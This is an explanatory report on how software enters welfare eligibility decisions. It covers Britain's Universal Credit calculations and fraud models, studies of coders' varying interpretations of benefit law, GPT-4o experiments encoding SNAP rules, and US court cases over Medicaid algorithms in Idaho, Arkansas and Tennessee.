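# Who decides when automated systems allocate welfare

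## How a benefit decision is made and where software enters it

Governments pay benefits to people who are poor, out of work, ill, disabled or caring for someone else. An agency must establish whether an applicant qualifies and for how much before it pays, and later check that the facts on file are still true. Officials once did all of this by hand, but agencies in many countries now use software for much of it. Some of these programs only calculate the award, while others use past cases to estimate how likely a claimant is to be cheating.

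Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays about 24 million people. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, a minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of which were still active. The minister said they had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. The law usually names a minister or an official as the decision-maker, but the result of a claim also depends on people who never meet the claimant, including the official who writes the guidance, the programmer and the payroll clerk at the claimant's employer.

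### One claim, from statute to tribunal

Ruth, an invented claimant, works part-time in a shop, rents a flat, and has one child and £7,000 in savings. She applies for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, which is means-tested and paid monthly. Claimants apply for it and manage it through an online account.

Parliament set the basic conditions for receiving the benefit, called eligibility rules, in the Welfare Reform Act 2012. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), lists them. Ruth must be an adult under pension age, live in Great Britain, not be in education, and accept a "claimant commitment", a record of what she will do to look for work and keep her account up to date. She may not have more than £16,000, and her income must be below a limit that depends on her household. There are exceptions, but a caseworker cannot add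 new ones because only Parliament can change the Act.

In the Social Security Act 1998, Parliament also allowed computers to apply such rules. Under section 2, either an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a decision. Australian law has a similar provision, which Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* cites.

Ministers set the figures by regulation and can change them with new regulations, though a court can strike a regulation down. At the 2023 rates in CPAG's study, a parent who gets help with rent can take home £379 a month before the benefit falls, and each pound above that reduces it by 55p. Every £250 of savings above £6,000 counts as £4.35 of monthly income. Suppose Ruth's maximum award is £1,200 and she takes home £979. Her pay reduces the award by 55% of £600, which is £330, and her savings reduce it by £17.40, so she receives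 £852.60.

The next layer is guidance, which senior officials can rewrite without going back to Parliament. The regulations let DWP decide how long Ruth has to accept her commitment, and its guidance gives her seven days, with more time for people who have complex needs. CPAG reports that DWP refused 6% of claims in 2022 because the claimant had not accepted in time. Such a refusal is a procedural denial, in which a person loses the benefit over a missed form, interview or deadline, without anyone finding that she is too well off to receive it. DWP publishes much of its guidance, including the *Decision makers' guide* and the newer manual that covers Universal Credit.

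Programmers and the officials who instruct them then turn statute, regulation and guidance into screens, menus and calculations. CPAG found, for example, that staff could refuse a claim by picking "failure to attend appointment" from a drop-down menu, although missing the first evidence interview is not in itself a legal ground for refusal. It estimated that up to 11% of claims in 2019, or hundreds of thousands, were refused for this reason, and that some of those claimants may have been entitled. DWP can change the menu, but Ruth cannot inspect the code behind it because, as Counsel notes, DWP has not published it, despite a government standard that departments should publish their code.

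DWP gets a claimant's pay details from her employer, through the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. *Real Time Information*, a DWP staff guide, explains that employers must report wages to the tax authority on or before payday. Every day DWP sends the tax authority a list of working claimants and receives their pay records in return. The award therefore depends on what a payroll clerk enters, and clerks make mistakes. One adviser told CPAG of an employer who had entered a worker's pay for the year to date as a single month's wage, so the system showed earnings of £12,723. Two claimants waited two months for their first payment because of wages they had never received. DWP may use payslips or bank statements instead, but only if somebody notices that the reported figure is wrong.

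Just after each monthly assessment period ends, the software collects the earnings figure, adds up the elements of the award, makes the deductions and sends the result for payment. Whether anyone has "decided" anything at this point is disputed. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, gives DWP's position that the department automates processing steps and the decisions remain the minister's. But JUSTICE explains that when new pay data changes an award, the change does not count in law as a decision. Ruth must dispute the earnings figure and ask for a decision before she has something to challenge.

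A calculation can also follow the regulations exactly and still produce a bad result. Suppose Ruth's employer pays her on the last Friday of the month, and two wages fall in one assessment period and none in the next. Her award drops to £314.15 and then rises to £1,182.60. Over the two months she is £208.45 worse off than she would be with one wage in each, because her £379 allowance goes unused in the month without pay. No caseworker could have corrected this for her. Four working single mothers took the problem to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that counting both wages in one period was so irrational as to be unlawful. Ministers then replaced the rule through the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020, which let DWP move one of the wages into a neighbouring period.

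Ruth learns the result from a statement in her account. According to the housing charity Shelter, a decision letter on a claim must tell her about her right of appeal, the time limits, and her right to ask for written reasons within a month. Staff guidance in DWP's *Mandatory Reconsiderations* requires those reasons to be personal to her and to set out the law. The monthly statement gives much less information. Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, an article that shares its title with the CPAG study, reports that when DWP corrects an award, the new statement overwrites the old one. Ruth then cannot compare the two, and the payment history in her account does not match her bank's. Mears argues that DWP could fix this fairly cheaply.

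DWP can reopen an award after payments begin, and software helps choose whose award it reopens. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, describes automated selection for Targeted Case Review, a scheme in which DWP demands documents from people already receiving Universal Credit.

If Ruth thinks a decision is wrong, she must first ask DWP to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. She can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. The tribunal can replace the decision with one that is better or worse for her but cannot change the law, as Turn2us' *Challenging a Universal Credit decision* warns claimants. Reaching the tribunal can be hard. Mears found that the online account had no dedicated function for requesting a reconsideration. Claimants usually write a note in the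 same journal they use to rearrange appointments, and some officials simply reply that the award is correct. In the Upper Tribunal's *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), DWP had declined to issue a reconsideration notice because a "policy issue" was involved, and the First-tier Tribunal had thrown out the man's appeal because he had no notice. The Upper Tribunal allowed his appeal.

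### Four kinds of system

The program that calculates Ruth's award is a rule engine, software that applies written eligibility rules to the facts of a claim. It always gives the same answer for the same facts. A wrong answer comes from a wrong fact, a badly coded rule, or a rule that was bad to begin with.

Data matching compares a claim with other records to find discrepancies. Under a 2025 Act, DWP can issue notices that require banks to search the accounts they hold. The consumer group Which? gives two of the signs that banks look for: more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit, and an apparent stay abroad of over four weeks while receiving Pension Credit, a benefit for older people. If Ruth's mother moved £12,000 into Ruth's account for a few days to pay a care home, and this took Ruth's balance over £16,000, the match would be accurate but Ruth might still be entitled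 to her full award. According to CPAG, a match leads to DWP's ordinary checks, and DWP promises that a human will be involved in any later decision about the award. In *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer published by UK Parliament, DWP confirmed on 2 November 2026 that it had issued the first notice and begun a test phase, but it declined to give details. A week later, Lynch (2026) reported in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* that the Chancellor had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people trying to claim Universal Credit. It is unclear whether that decision extends to the notices.

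A risk score estimates, from past cases, how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and DWP scores these requests with a model trained on the outcomes of earlier ones. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record published in December 2025, high-scoring requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. DWP mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group and does not tell the employee the score or whether the model selected the request.

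The fourth kind, the proxy means test, is a formula for places where the state cannot check incomes. It estimates a household's poverty from traits an interviewer can observe. Analysts take a survey that measured what some households spend, work out how well features such as floor material, family size or motorbike ownership predict that spending, and apply the resulting weights to everyone else. Households whose estimated spending falls below a cut-off get the money. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, also turns household data into poverty classifications that determine eligibility for support, according to a case study summarised in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*.

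Rule engines and proxy means tests usually settle the outcome, because their output is the award or the person's place on the list. Data matching and risk scores determine which cases staff examine. Agencies cite this difference when they say that no machine refuses anyone. That seems accurate for DWP's advances model, in which staff make any decision to refuse a flagged request and many approvals are automatic. But being flagged can still delay a payment. The BBC's *Universal Credit*, a 2023 news report, said that DWP held back a flagged advance until staff had dealt with it. For flagged requests that staff go on to approve, DWP puts the median extra delay at one day compared with requests that go through automatically.

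### Errors, base rates and thresholds

Any system that selects people for support makes two kinds of error. An exclusion error leaves out someone who is entitled to support or whom a programme is meant to reach. An inclusion error pays someone outside that group. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, measures exclusion error as the share of poor households that the formula misses, and inclusion error as the share of selected households that are not poor. Suppose a village has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and a programme has 200 places. If 120 places go to poor households, both error rates are 40%, because 80 of the 200 poor households miss out and 80 of the 200 places go to households that are not poor.

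Evaluating a fraud model requires two further measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that turn out to be wrong or fraudulent. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags. People often confuse the two measures, which can differ enormously.

In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% (2,000) are fraudulent. Its model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, which gives 1,200 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones. Although the false positive rate is only 5%, precision is about 20% (1,200 of 6,100), so about four in five of the flagged claims are honest.

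The cause is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same model would have a precision of 57% if the base rate were 10%. Because precision depends on the base rate, a comparison with chance is hard to interpret on its own. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample, which may mean that its hit rate is three times as high. In that case, 6% of the model's flags would be right if 2% of the random sample were fraudulent, and 30% would be right if 10% of the sample were.

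A risk model produces a number for each claim, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a claim goes to an investigator. Continuing the invented example, the agency might have these options:

| Threshold | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 (30%) | 980 (1%) | 38% | 1,400 |
| Middle | 1,200 (60%) | 4,900 (5%) | 20% | 800 |
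| Low | 1,600 (80%) | 14,700 (15%) | 10% | 400 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 600 more fraudulent claims but puts 3,920 more honest people under examination, between six and seven for each extra fraud. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 400 and puts another 9,800 honest people under examination, nearly 25 for each extra fraud. A statistician can calculate these ratios, but which one is acceptable depends on how much money each fraud costs, how many investigators the agency employs, and what a delay does to someone who has asked for an advance because she cannot pay her bills. These are policy questions, even when an analyst answers them by adjusting a setting. Choosing between measures of fairness, which can conflict with one another, is also a policy question.

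### The case for automation, and the worry

Agencies want software partly because it is fast. Before DWP had the advances model and other data-driven checks, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment in person to get an advance. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and because checks are now targeted, most applicants don't have to attend. Software also handles similar cases the same way, which is hard for a large workforce of officials.

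Money is the other large part of the case. According to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, and its counter-fraud work of all kinds saved about £4.5 billion over the three years to March 2025. The bank notices are projected to save £1.2 billion over five years.

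Automation can also help claimants. If Ruth began caring for her mother and claimed carer's allowance, a separate benefit, the software would deduct the allowance from her Universal Credit as income. But it would not add Universal Credit's extra amount for carers unless she reported that she was one, even though DWP already held the information. Mears treats this as a failure to use data, and JUSTICE also found that claimants would gain if DWP automated some steps it had left manual. Critics of these systems often want different software, designed around what claimants are entitled to.

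The worry is that a mistake in code affects everyone it applies to at once, and that they cannot see it. Discretion, the room to choose between outcomes that the law permits, also moves from caseworkers to designers. And a model trained on past investigations may flag some groups for checks more often than others. Big Brother Watch, using internal DWP documents, reports statistically significant disparities in the advances model by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. DWP judges that concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment are minimal. Both draw on much the same analysis but disagree about how large a disparity must be to matter.

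### Reading the evidence

Court cases and public inquiries give the fullest accounts of how a system failed, because judges and commissioners can compel officials to produce documents. But because they start from a failure, they cannot show how often such systems go wrong. Charity files have a similar bias. CPAG interviewed 28 claimants and 13 advisers and drew on a bank of problem cases, which helps identify faults but is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

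Agencies have the complete data and decide what to count. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments in the year to March 2026 at £9.9 billion and underpayments through official error at £1.2 billion. Since the 2024 edition, DWP has reported money that claimants lose through their own mistakes in a separate publication, so the headline underpayment figure excludes it. In a second answer that UK Parliament published on 2 November 2026, DWP said it could not divide the projected savings from the bank notices between fraud, claimants' errors and its own errors. DWP also withholds the scale of use and the training data from its public record of the advances model.

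Outside auditors can test a model directly, but usually only if an agency has agreed to share it or a court has ordered its release. Field studies can track what happens to real claimants when an agency introduces a system, though only where records exist from before and after. Experiments with caseworkers isolate the effect of a score on their judgement, usually using invented files with no real benefits at stake. Surveys record what people think of automated decisions, but many respondents have never depended on one.

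## Turning benefit law into code: theory and coding studies

The idea that software moves discretion from caseworkers to designers builds on research about public officials done before most of them had computers.

### Where discretion goes

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that officials who deal directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, make policy as well as carry it out. In his account, they have too many cases for the time available, their instructions are often vague or contradictory, and their managers cannot watch most of what they do. They cope by developing routines for deciding whom to believe, which documents to insist on and how much help to offer. These routines affect who gets what, so claimants experience them as the policy. A new statute may therefore change little unless the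 routines change too.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002) that computers were taking away officials' freedom to judge cases in agencies that process large numbers of similar ones. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official judges each case from a paper file. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters facts into a computer that structures the questions and often the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly every case, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or deal with the public. Their main examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Universal Credit combines the screen-level and system-level types. Software calculates the monthly award, but an official may still refuse a claim by choosing a reason from a menu.

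Bovens and Zouridis thought that automation shifts discretion to the people who turn a statute into code. A program needs an answer for every case it processes, and a statute rarely supplies them all. The people writing the code must fill the gaps, and their choices then apply to everyone. The usual constitutional checks were designed for legislators and officials, so they may not cover the people who make these choices.

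Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made this into a legal objection in "Technological Due Process" (2008). A US agency that wants to change a binding rule must usually publish a draft and invite comments. Before it takes a benefit away from someone, it must usually tell them why and let them contest the decision. But a programmer who misreads a rule, or fills a gap in it, changes the rule for everybody with no draft and no comments. This also weakens the individual protections, because the agency cannot explain a change it does not know about, and a hearing officer may trust the computer. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars". *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word appeared in no legal text or administrative guidance. A care formula in Arkansas later brought similar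 questions before the courts.

The main reply comes from supporters of "rules as code", the practice of publishing an official version of a rule that computers can run. They argue that an agency can publish its code and test it on thousands of invented claims before it affects anyone, whereas nobody could inspect the habits that guided Lipsky's caseworkers. The code also treats similar cases alike. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), a report by researchers at Georgetown University, proposes that officials review the law, a plain-language version of its logic and the code side by side. Policymakers could also use the code to estimate the effects of a change before making it.

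On this view, coding involves choices, but publication and testing can control them. However, uniformity helps claimants only if the code is correct, and the Georgetown researchers also found that no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

### What people do with the same statute

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers used to treat coding a law as a largely literal translation. More recent work questions this, partly because coders write different code from the same legal text.

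In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained coders separately encoded the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act. The sections let people use protected works for purposes such as study, criticism and satire. On average, two coders shared only 4% of their basic terms and none of their rules. The following week, the coders spent two hours agreeing on key terms and then separately encoded three other sections. The overlap in terms rose to 58%, but the overlap in rules rose to only 1%.

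Much of the difference was trivial, such as naming and tense. After the researchers standardised these, the overlap in rules was 17% for the first week and 39% for the second. The remaining differences need not affect anyone, because a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two and get the same answers. The experiment therefore shows how much freedom coders have, but not how often their code would give different results in a real case.

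Escher and colleagues did check whether the results were right. They asked 15 teams to build a website that would tell people whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code stopped a court from cancelling their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The text covered debts from fraud, debts for family support, and student loans. It also contained the phrase "undue hardship", which American courts interpret differently.

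No one disputed that, under the text, a person may have several kinds of debt and each needs its own answer. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from a team of computer scientists and one from a mixed team, although one computer scientist said the task "seems very simple". Several teams wrongly concluded that people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan, and some built this into their tools. Others thought that owing child support ruled out bankruptcy altogether.

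In the mixed teams, the law students often understood the text, but the code did not reflect their understanding. They wrote outlines and flowcharts that failed to cover people with several debts, and the computer scientists treated these documents as final. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together and eventually wrote the instructions as a series of "if" and "else" conditions.

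The teams made other kinds of mistakes on the hardship question. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship. Most federal appeals circuits require the debtor to prove three things, including a good-faith effort to repay, while two circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all the relevant circumstances. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into the tool and left the user to interpret it, two borrowed an unrelated legal definition, and one dropped it, so no student loan could qualify. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but made them too strict. The sixth left the question to an outside attorney.

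The participants were students who worked for less than five hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. Six mixed teams are also too few to show that lawyers make no difference. But thirteen tools got the clear part wrong, including five built by teams with a law student. This weakens the case for adding a lawyer to the team and for automating only clear rules, two common remedies for the problem Citron identified.

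### Testing a tool that the public was using

Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website tells people whether they are likely to be eligible for benefits before they fill in a full application. The state refused a request for the site's source code, so *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) tested the site from outside. Escher and Banovic built 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data, and in September 2019 had a program enter each one into the site. A researcher trained in both law and computer science encoded the eligibility rules from statutes and policy manuals. The study compared the site's answers with those produced by the encoded rules.

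| Benefit | Households eligible according to the website | Households eligible according to the researchers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 or 4,641 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 21,071 | 21,568 or 26,945 |

For child care, the site turned away every household, including at least 4.6% that seemed to qualify. For school meals, it mostly made the opposite error, accepting households that did not qualify. It classified a family of five with an income of $828,500 as eligible, although the limit was $55,815.

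For SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, the researchers traced some wrong refusals to one rule. Pennsylvania's policy manual excludes the earnings of a schoolchild aged 17 or under who lives with a parent. In one test family, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The site classed them as ineligible because it added the son's wages, which put them above the $41,200 limit for four people. When a researcher changed his wages to zero, the site classed the family as eligible. The site also asked women and girls interested in cash assistance whether they had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic found no basis for this question in the cash assistance manual, and the answer did not change any result.

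The audit supports part of the case for code, since no caseworker could assess 68,983 invented households. But the outsiders had to do the testing themselves and make their own choices. Escher and Banovic describe eligibility rules as having only one correct interpretation, yet they coded two versions for child care and two for SNAP because the website does not collect every fact that the law uses, such as many expenses that SNAP lets a household deduct from its income. Somebody must decide whether a missing fact counts for or against the household, and Escher and Banovic would generally count it in the household's favour.

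The website gives advice and does not make decisions, so an error costs a family money only if it puts them off applying. The audit did not measure how often that happens.

### One claimant, two defensible answers

Pennsylvania's manual defines a SNAP household as "people who live together and buy and prepare meals together". This definition leaves unclear whether two people who live together and share only some of their meals are one household.

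Suppose Dana, an invented applicant, earns $30,000 and lives with her three children and her cousin, who earns $25,000. Nobody in the flat is elderly or disabled. The adults buy food and cook dinner together five nights a week, but otherwise eat separately. A programmer might encode the definition in either of these ways:

- `one_household = same_address and shared_dinners_per_week >= 4`
- `one_household = same_address and shared_meals_per_week > 10`

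A programmer could defend the dinner rule by arguing that people do most of their shopping and cooking for dinner. The rule puts Dana and her cousin in one household of five with an income of $55,000. The 2019 limit for five people, set at 160% of the federal poverty guideline, is $48,272, so Dana is ineligible, assuming her deductions are too small to help her under the state's other income test. The second rule counts all 21 meals in a week and requires the adults to share most of them. They share only five, so Dana and her children form a household of four. Her $30,000 income is well below the $41,200 limit for four people, so she qualifies.

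The definition does not say how many meals people must share, so neither programmer has misread it. Better testing would not settle the matter, because someone must first decide what the right answer is. A legislature or agency could set a number, or a court could choose between the readings, but if none of them does, the programmer makes the policy by choosing one.

The programmer could instead ask Dana whether she buys and prepares meals with her cousin, yes or no. That leaves the ambiguity for an applicant to resolve when she may not know what depends on her answer, much as six of the bankruptcy teams did with "undue hardship". Pennsylvania's website is cruder. It has no explanation of whom to include in a household and treats everyone on the form as eating together, so Dana fails if she lists her cousin.

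Sending such cases to a caseworker would bring back the discretion that Lipsky described, and two caseworkers might disagree. But a caseworker could at least ask Dana how she and her cousin shop and cook.

### Language models as coders

An agency can now ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to write the code. In a challenge that began in June 2024, twelve teams tried generative AI on benefit rules, for tasks ranging from eligibility screening to turning policy into software. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy* describes the challenge. The Georgetown researchers ran their own experiments during it and published them in the report on rules as code.

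In one experiment, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Working from its training alone, the model got none of the income and asset limits right. It did much better on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. After the researchers added a step that retrieved relevant passages from policy documents, the model filled in nearly everything correctly. One of its remaining errors was how long a Georgia household can receive SNAP before renewing. The relevant passage was missing from the researchers' collection, and the model gave a wrong answer based on the passages it had.

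Writing a working program was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o an extract from Georgia's manual and asked for code to determine whether a SNAP applicant must register for work. With brief instructions, GPT-4o wrote a program that could crash because it relied on a fact about schooling that it never collected from the applicant. With detailed instructions, the output was partly correct.

The researchers also had the model summarise the policy, turn the summary into an outline and then write the code. They had expected this to help, but errors built up and the final program did not run. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who are medically unfit or care for a child under six, which was harsher than the policy. The outline then exempted every carer, regardless of whom they cared for, which was more generous than the policy.

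Digital Government Hub tested code for only one rule in one state, and had no test cases prepared by policy experts to score it against. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models are much better at programming, so these failures are a poor guide to how well a current model would code the same rule. But better programming alone would not supply a page missing from the collection, or tell a model how many shared dinners make people one household.

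*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) proposes a different use that doesn't require turning the policy into code first. After a caseworker reaches a preliminary decision, a language model would check the case file against the state's written instructions to caseworkers and flag possible errors for a person to review before payment. The proposal rests on a simulation that assumes 80% of flags are correct and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine, so every 100 flags would lead to 64 corrections. Because the simulation assumes the model's accuracy, it can estimate what such a checker would be worth but cannot show that any model is that accurate.

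Such a checker would also change the argument about visibility, because outsiders could read the instructions and test the model on invented cases but would have no coded rule to inspect.

### Avola, a rule engine with a caseworker

Caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who qualifies for welfare with the help of Avola, a rule engine that encodes the written laws on eligibility. Avola is a "no-code" product, so people can build its rules without writing conventional code. A contractor, Bizzomate, developed the system, and legal experts check the encoded rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that the municipal official who manages Avola sees it as a way to put the municipality's policy into practice.

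Avola is what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level system. It produces a recommendation, and the caseworker makes the decision. She is responsible for noticing when a record is out of date or the recommendation is wrong, and she may depart from the recommendation. The city stresses in its public algorithm register that she has the final say.

It is less clear how much freedom the caseworker has in practice. The study included four municipal employees, two people from the ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations, but no caseworkers. One of the civil society participants pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, or may have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing. De Troya and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which an eligible person loses the benefit because Avola uses an outdated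 record and the caseworker accepts the result, thinking the software simply applies the law.

The city's own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights mentions legal tests before the software goes into use but does not describe them. Asked how the city measures errors, the officials who completed the assessment replied that error does occur but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The contractor may keep better records. If it does not, the city could measure Avola's errors by running invented households through it, a method Escher and Banovic used in Pennsylvania.

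## Court cases over automated eligibility and care assessments

When an agency keeps its formula secret or doesn't measure its errors, people who lose support may have to sue to find out why. Lawsuits in three American states and South Africa have exposed faults in data, code, official letters and rules. The American cases all concern Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States run Medicaid under federal rules and fund it jointly with the federal government.

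### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for help that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. According to *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, an early ruling in the Idaho case, the state sets a yearly spending limit for each person. An assessor working for a contractor records the person's needs, and software called the budget tool calculates the limit from those entries.

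When Idaho cut many people's support, it refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented the people who sued. They won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015.

The plaintiffs' side could then examine the data behind the formula, which used past records to predict what people would need. In an interview with Jay Stanley, "Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case" (2017), the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, Richard Eppink, said the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. The state's own tests had also found differences between regions that nobody could explain.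 The software could therefore produce a budget that was far too low even if an assessor recorded everything about a person correctly.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill decided the main claims in *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016). Eppink said Winmill found that the formula gave many people arbitrary results and so violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment when the state takes something away. ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) reports that Winmill ordered "substantial additional safeguards". National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the state later agreed in a settlement to write down what a person must show to get a higher budget, let people copy their assessment records, and explain budget changes more clearly. The state could still use a formula, and by 2017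 it was developing a new one.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care to give. Under a 2015 rule, a nurse still asked the questions but an algorithm set the hours. The people who sued said this cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of an early ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The programme served about 8,800 people, many of whom lost hours.

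Colin Lecher explained how an algorithm turned assessment answers into hours of care in "What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care" (2018), an article for the Verge. The algorithm used about 60 symptoms, conditions and other descriptions, such as weight loss or use of a ventilator, to sort people into groups. Each group had a set number of hours, so one changed answer could move someone into a group with much less care. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

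Lecher also reported two coding errors that emerged during the lawsuit. The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom were given too few hours. Someone who received only their final number of hours could not have spotted either mistake.

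In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules behind it, as Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula* (2018) reports. The ban applied until the department adopted the rules properly, and it did not depend on the errors described above. The ruling was close to Citron's objection that agencies can use software to change binding rules without the usual public notice and comment.

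The ban had little lasting effect. The department proposed an emergency rule that used the same method, and a legislative committee approved it that week. Griffen blocked this rule too and held the department in contempt. But in April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled that the department had followed the proper emergency procedure, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). In a dissent quoted by Arkansas Online, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" Griffen's order.

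A week before that decision, the same court had dismissed the department's appeal against the original ban. Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, explained that there was nothing left to decide because the department had by then adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted the ban. Since the plaintiffs had won on procedural grounds, the department could respond by changing its procedure.

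### Who answered for Tennessee's software

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it began using TEDS, a rule engine that can approve or end coverage without a person looking at the case. The consulting firm Deloitte designed and built the system. Gizmodo puts the cost, including the work of other contractors, at more than $400 million.

In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee described what went wrong with TEDS, the state's Medicaid eligibility system. Some of the worst errors affected people who received, or had once received, Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people with low incomes who are elderly or disabled. Some people who lose SSI can keep Medicaid under special categories that ignore part of their other income. For several months, TEDS did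 not reliably load the markers for these categories. Staff were supposed to look for them elsewhere in the data but did not always do so.

Michael Hill, for example, qualified as a "disabled adult child". When TennCare moved his record into TEDS, it went into the wrong category, which had different income rules. His income was over the limit for that category, so TEDS began to end his coverage.

The transfer also put people into the wrong households. TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family because both had the same case number in the old system. TEDS then sent requests for information to the wrong address, so Davis never saw them. When she did not reply, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. TennCare's mistake had caused this procedural denial, and Davis could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way of knowing whom else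 it had put in the wrong household and relied on people to appeal or apply again.

Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, lost her TennCare coverage even though she still received SSI, which entitled her to it. TennCare asked her to say what mistake it had made and closed her first appeal because, it said, she had not supplied the facts it needed. She applied twice more, but TennCare repeated the error and refused her both times. It checked her SSI record and restored her coverage only after the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal charity, sent a letter. By then she had gone two months without coverage and had avoided treatment because she could not pay for it.

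TennCare's letters cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the specific rule behind a decision, which made mistakes hard to identify. More than 179,000 people received such a letter. Kimberly Hagan, the official in charge of eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said TennCare had put other system changes first. TennCare kept using the general citation until December 2022.

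Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs won, at least in part, on ten of the fifteen issues the court considered. They did not prove some of their other claims, including that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people.

The plaintiffs sued TennCare's director in his official capacity and did not sue Deloitte. Crenshaw found that Hagan had the final say over the design of TEDS and still decides on updates, although Deloitte maintains the system. The state was therefore responsible for code that a supplier had written. Staff also made mistakes. In 2023 an employee wrongly started the process of ending another man's coverage because a marker was missing from its "normal place" in the system.

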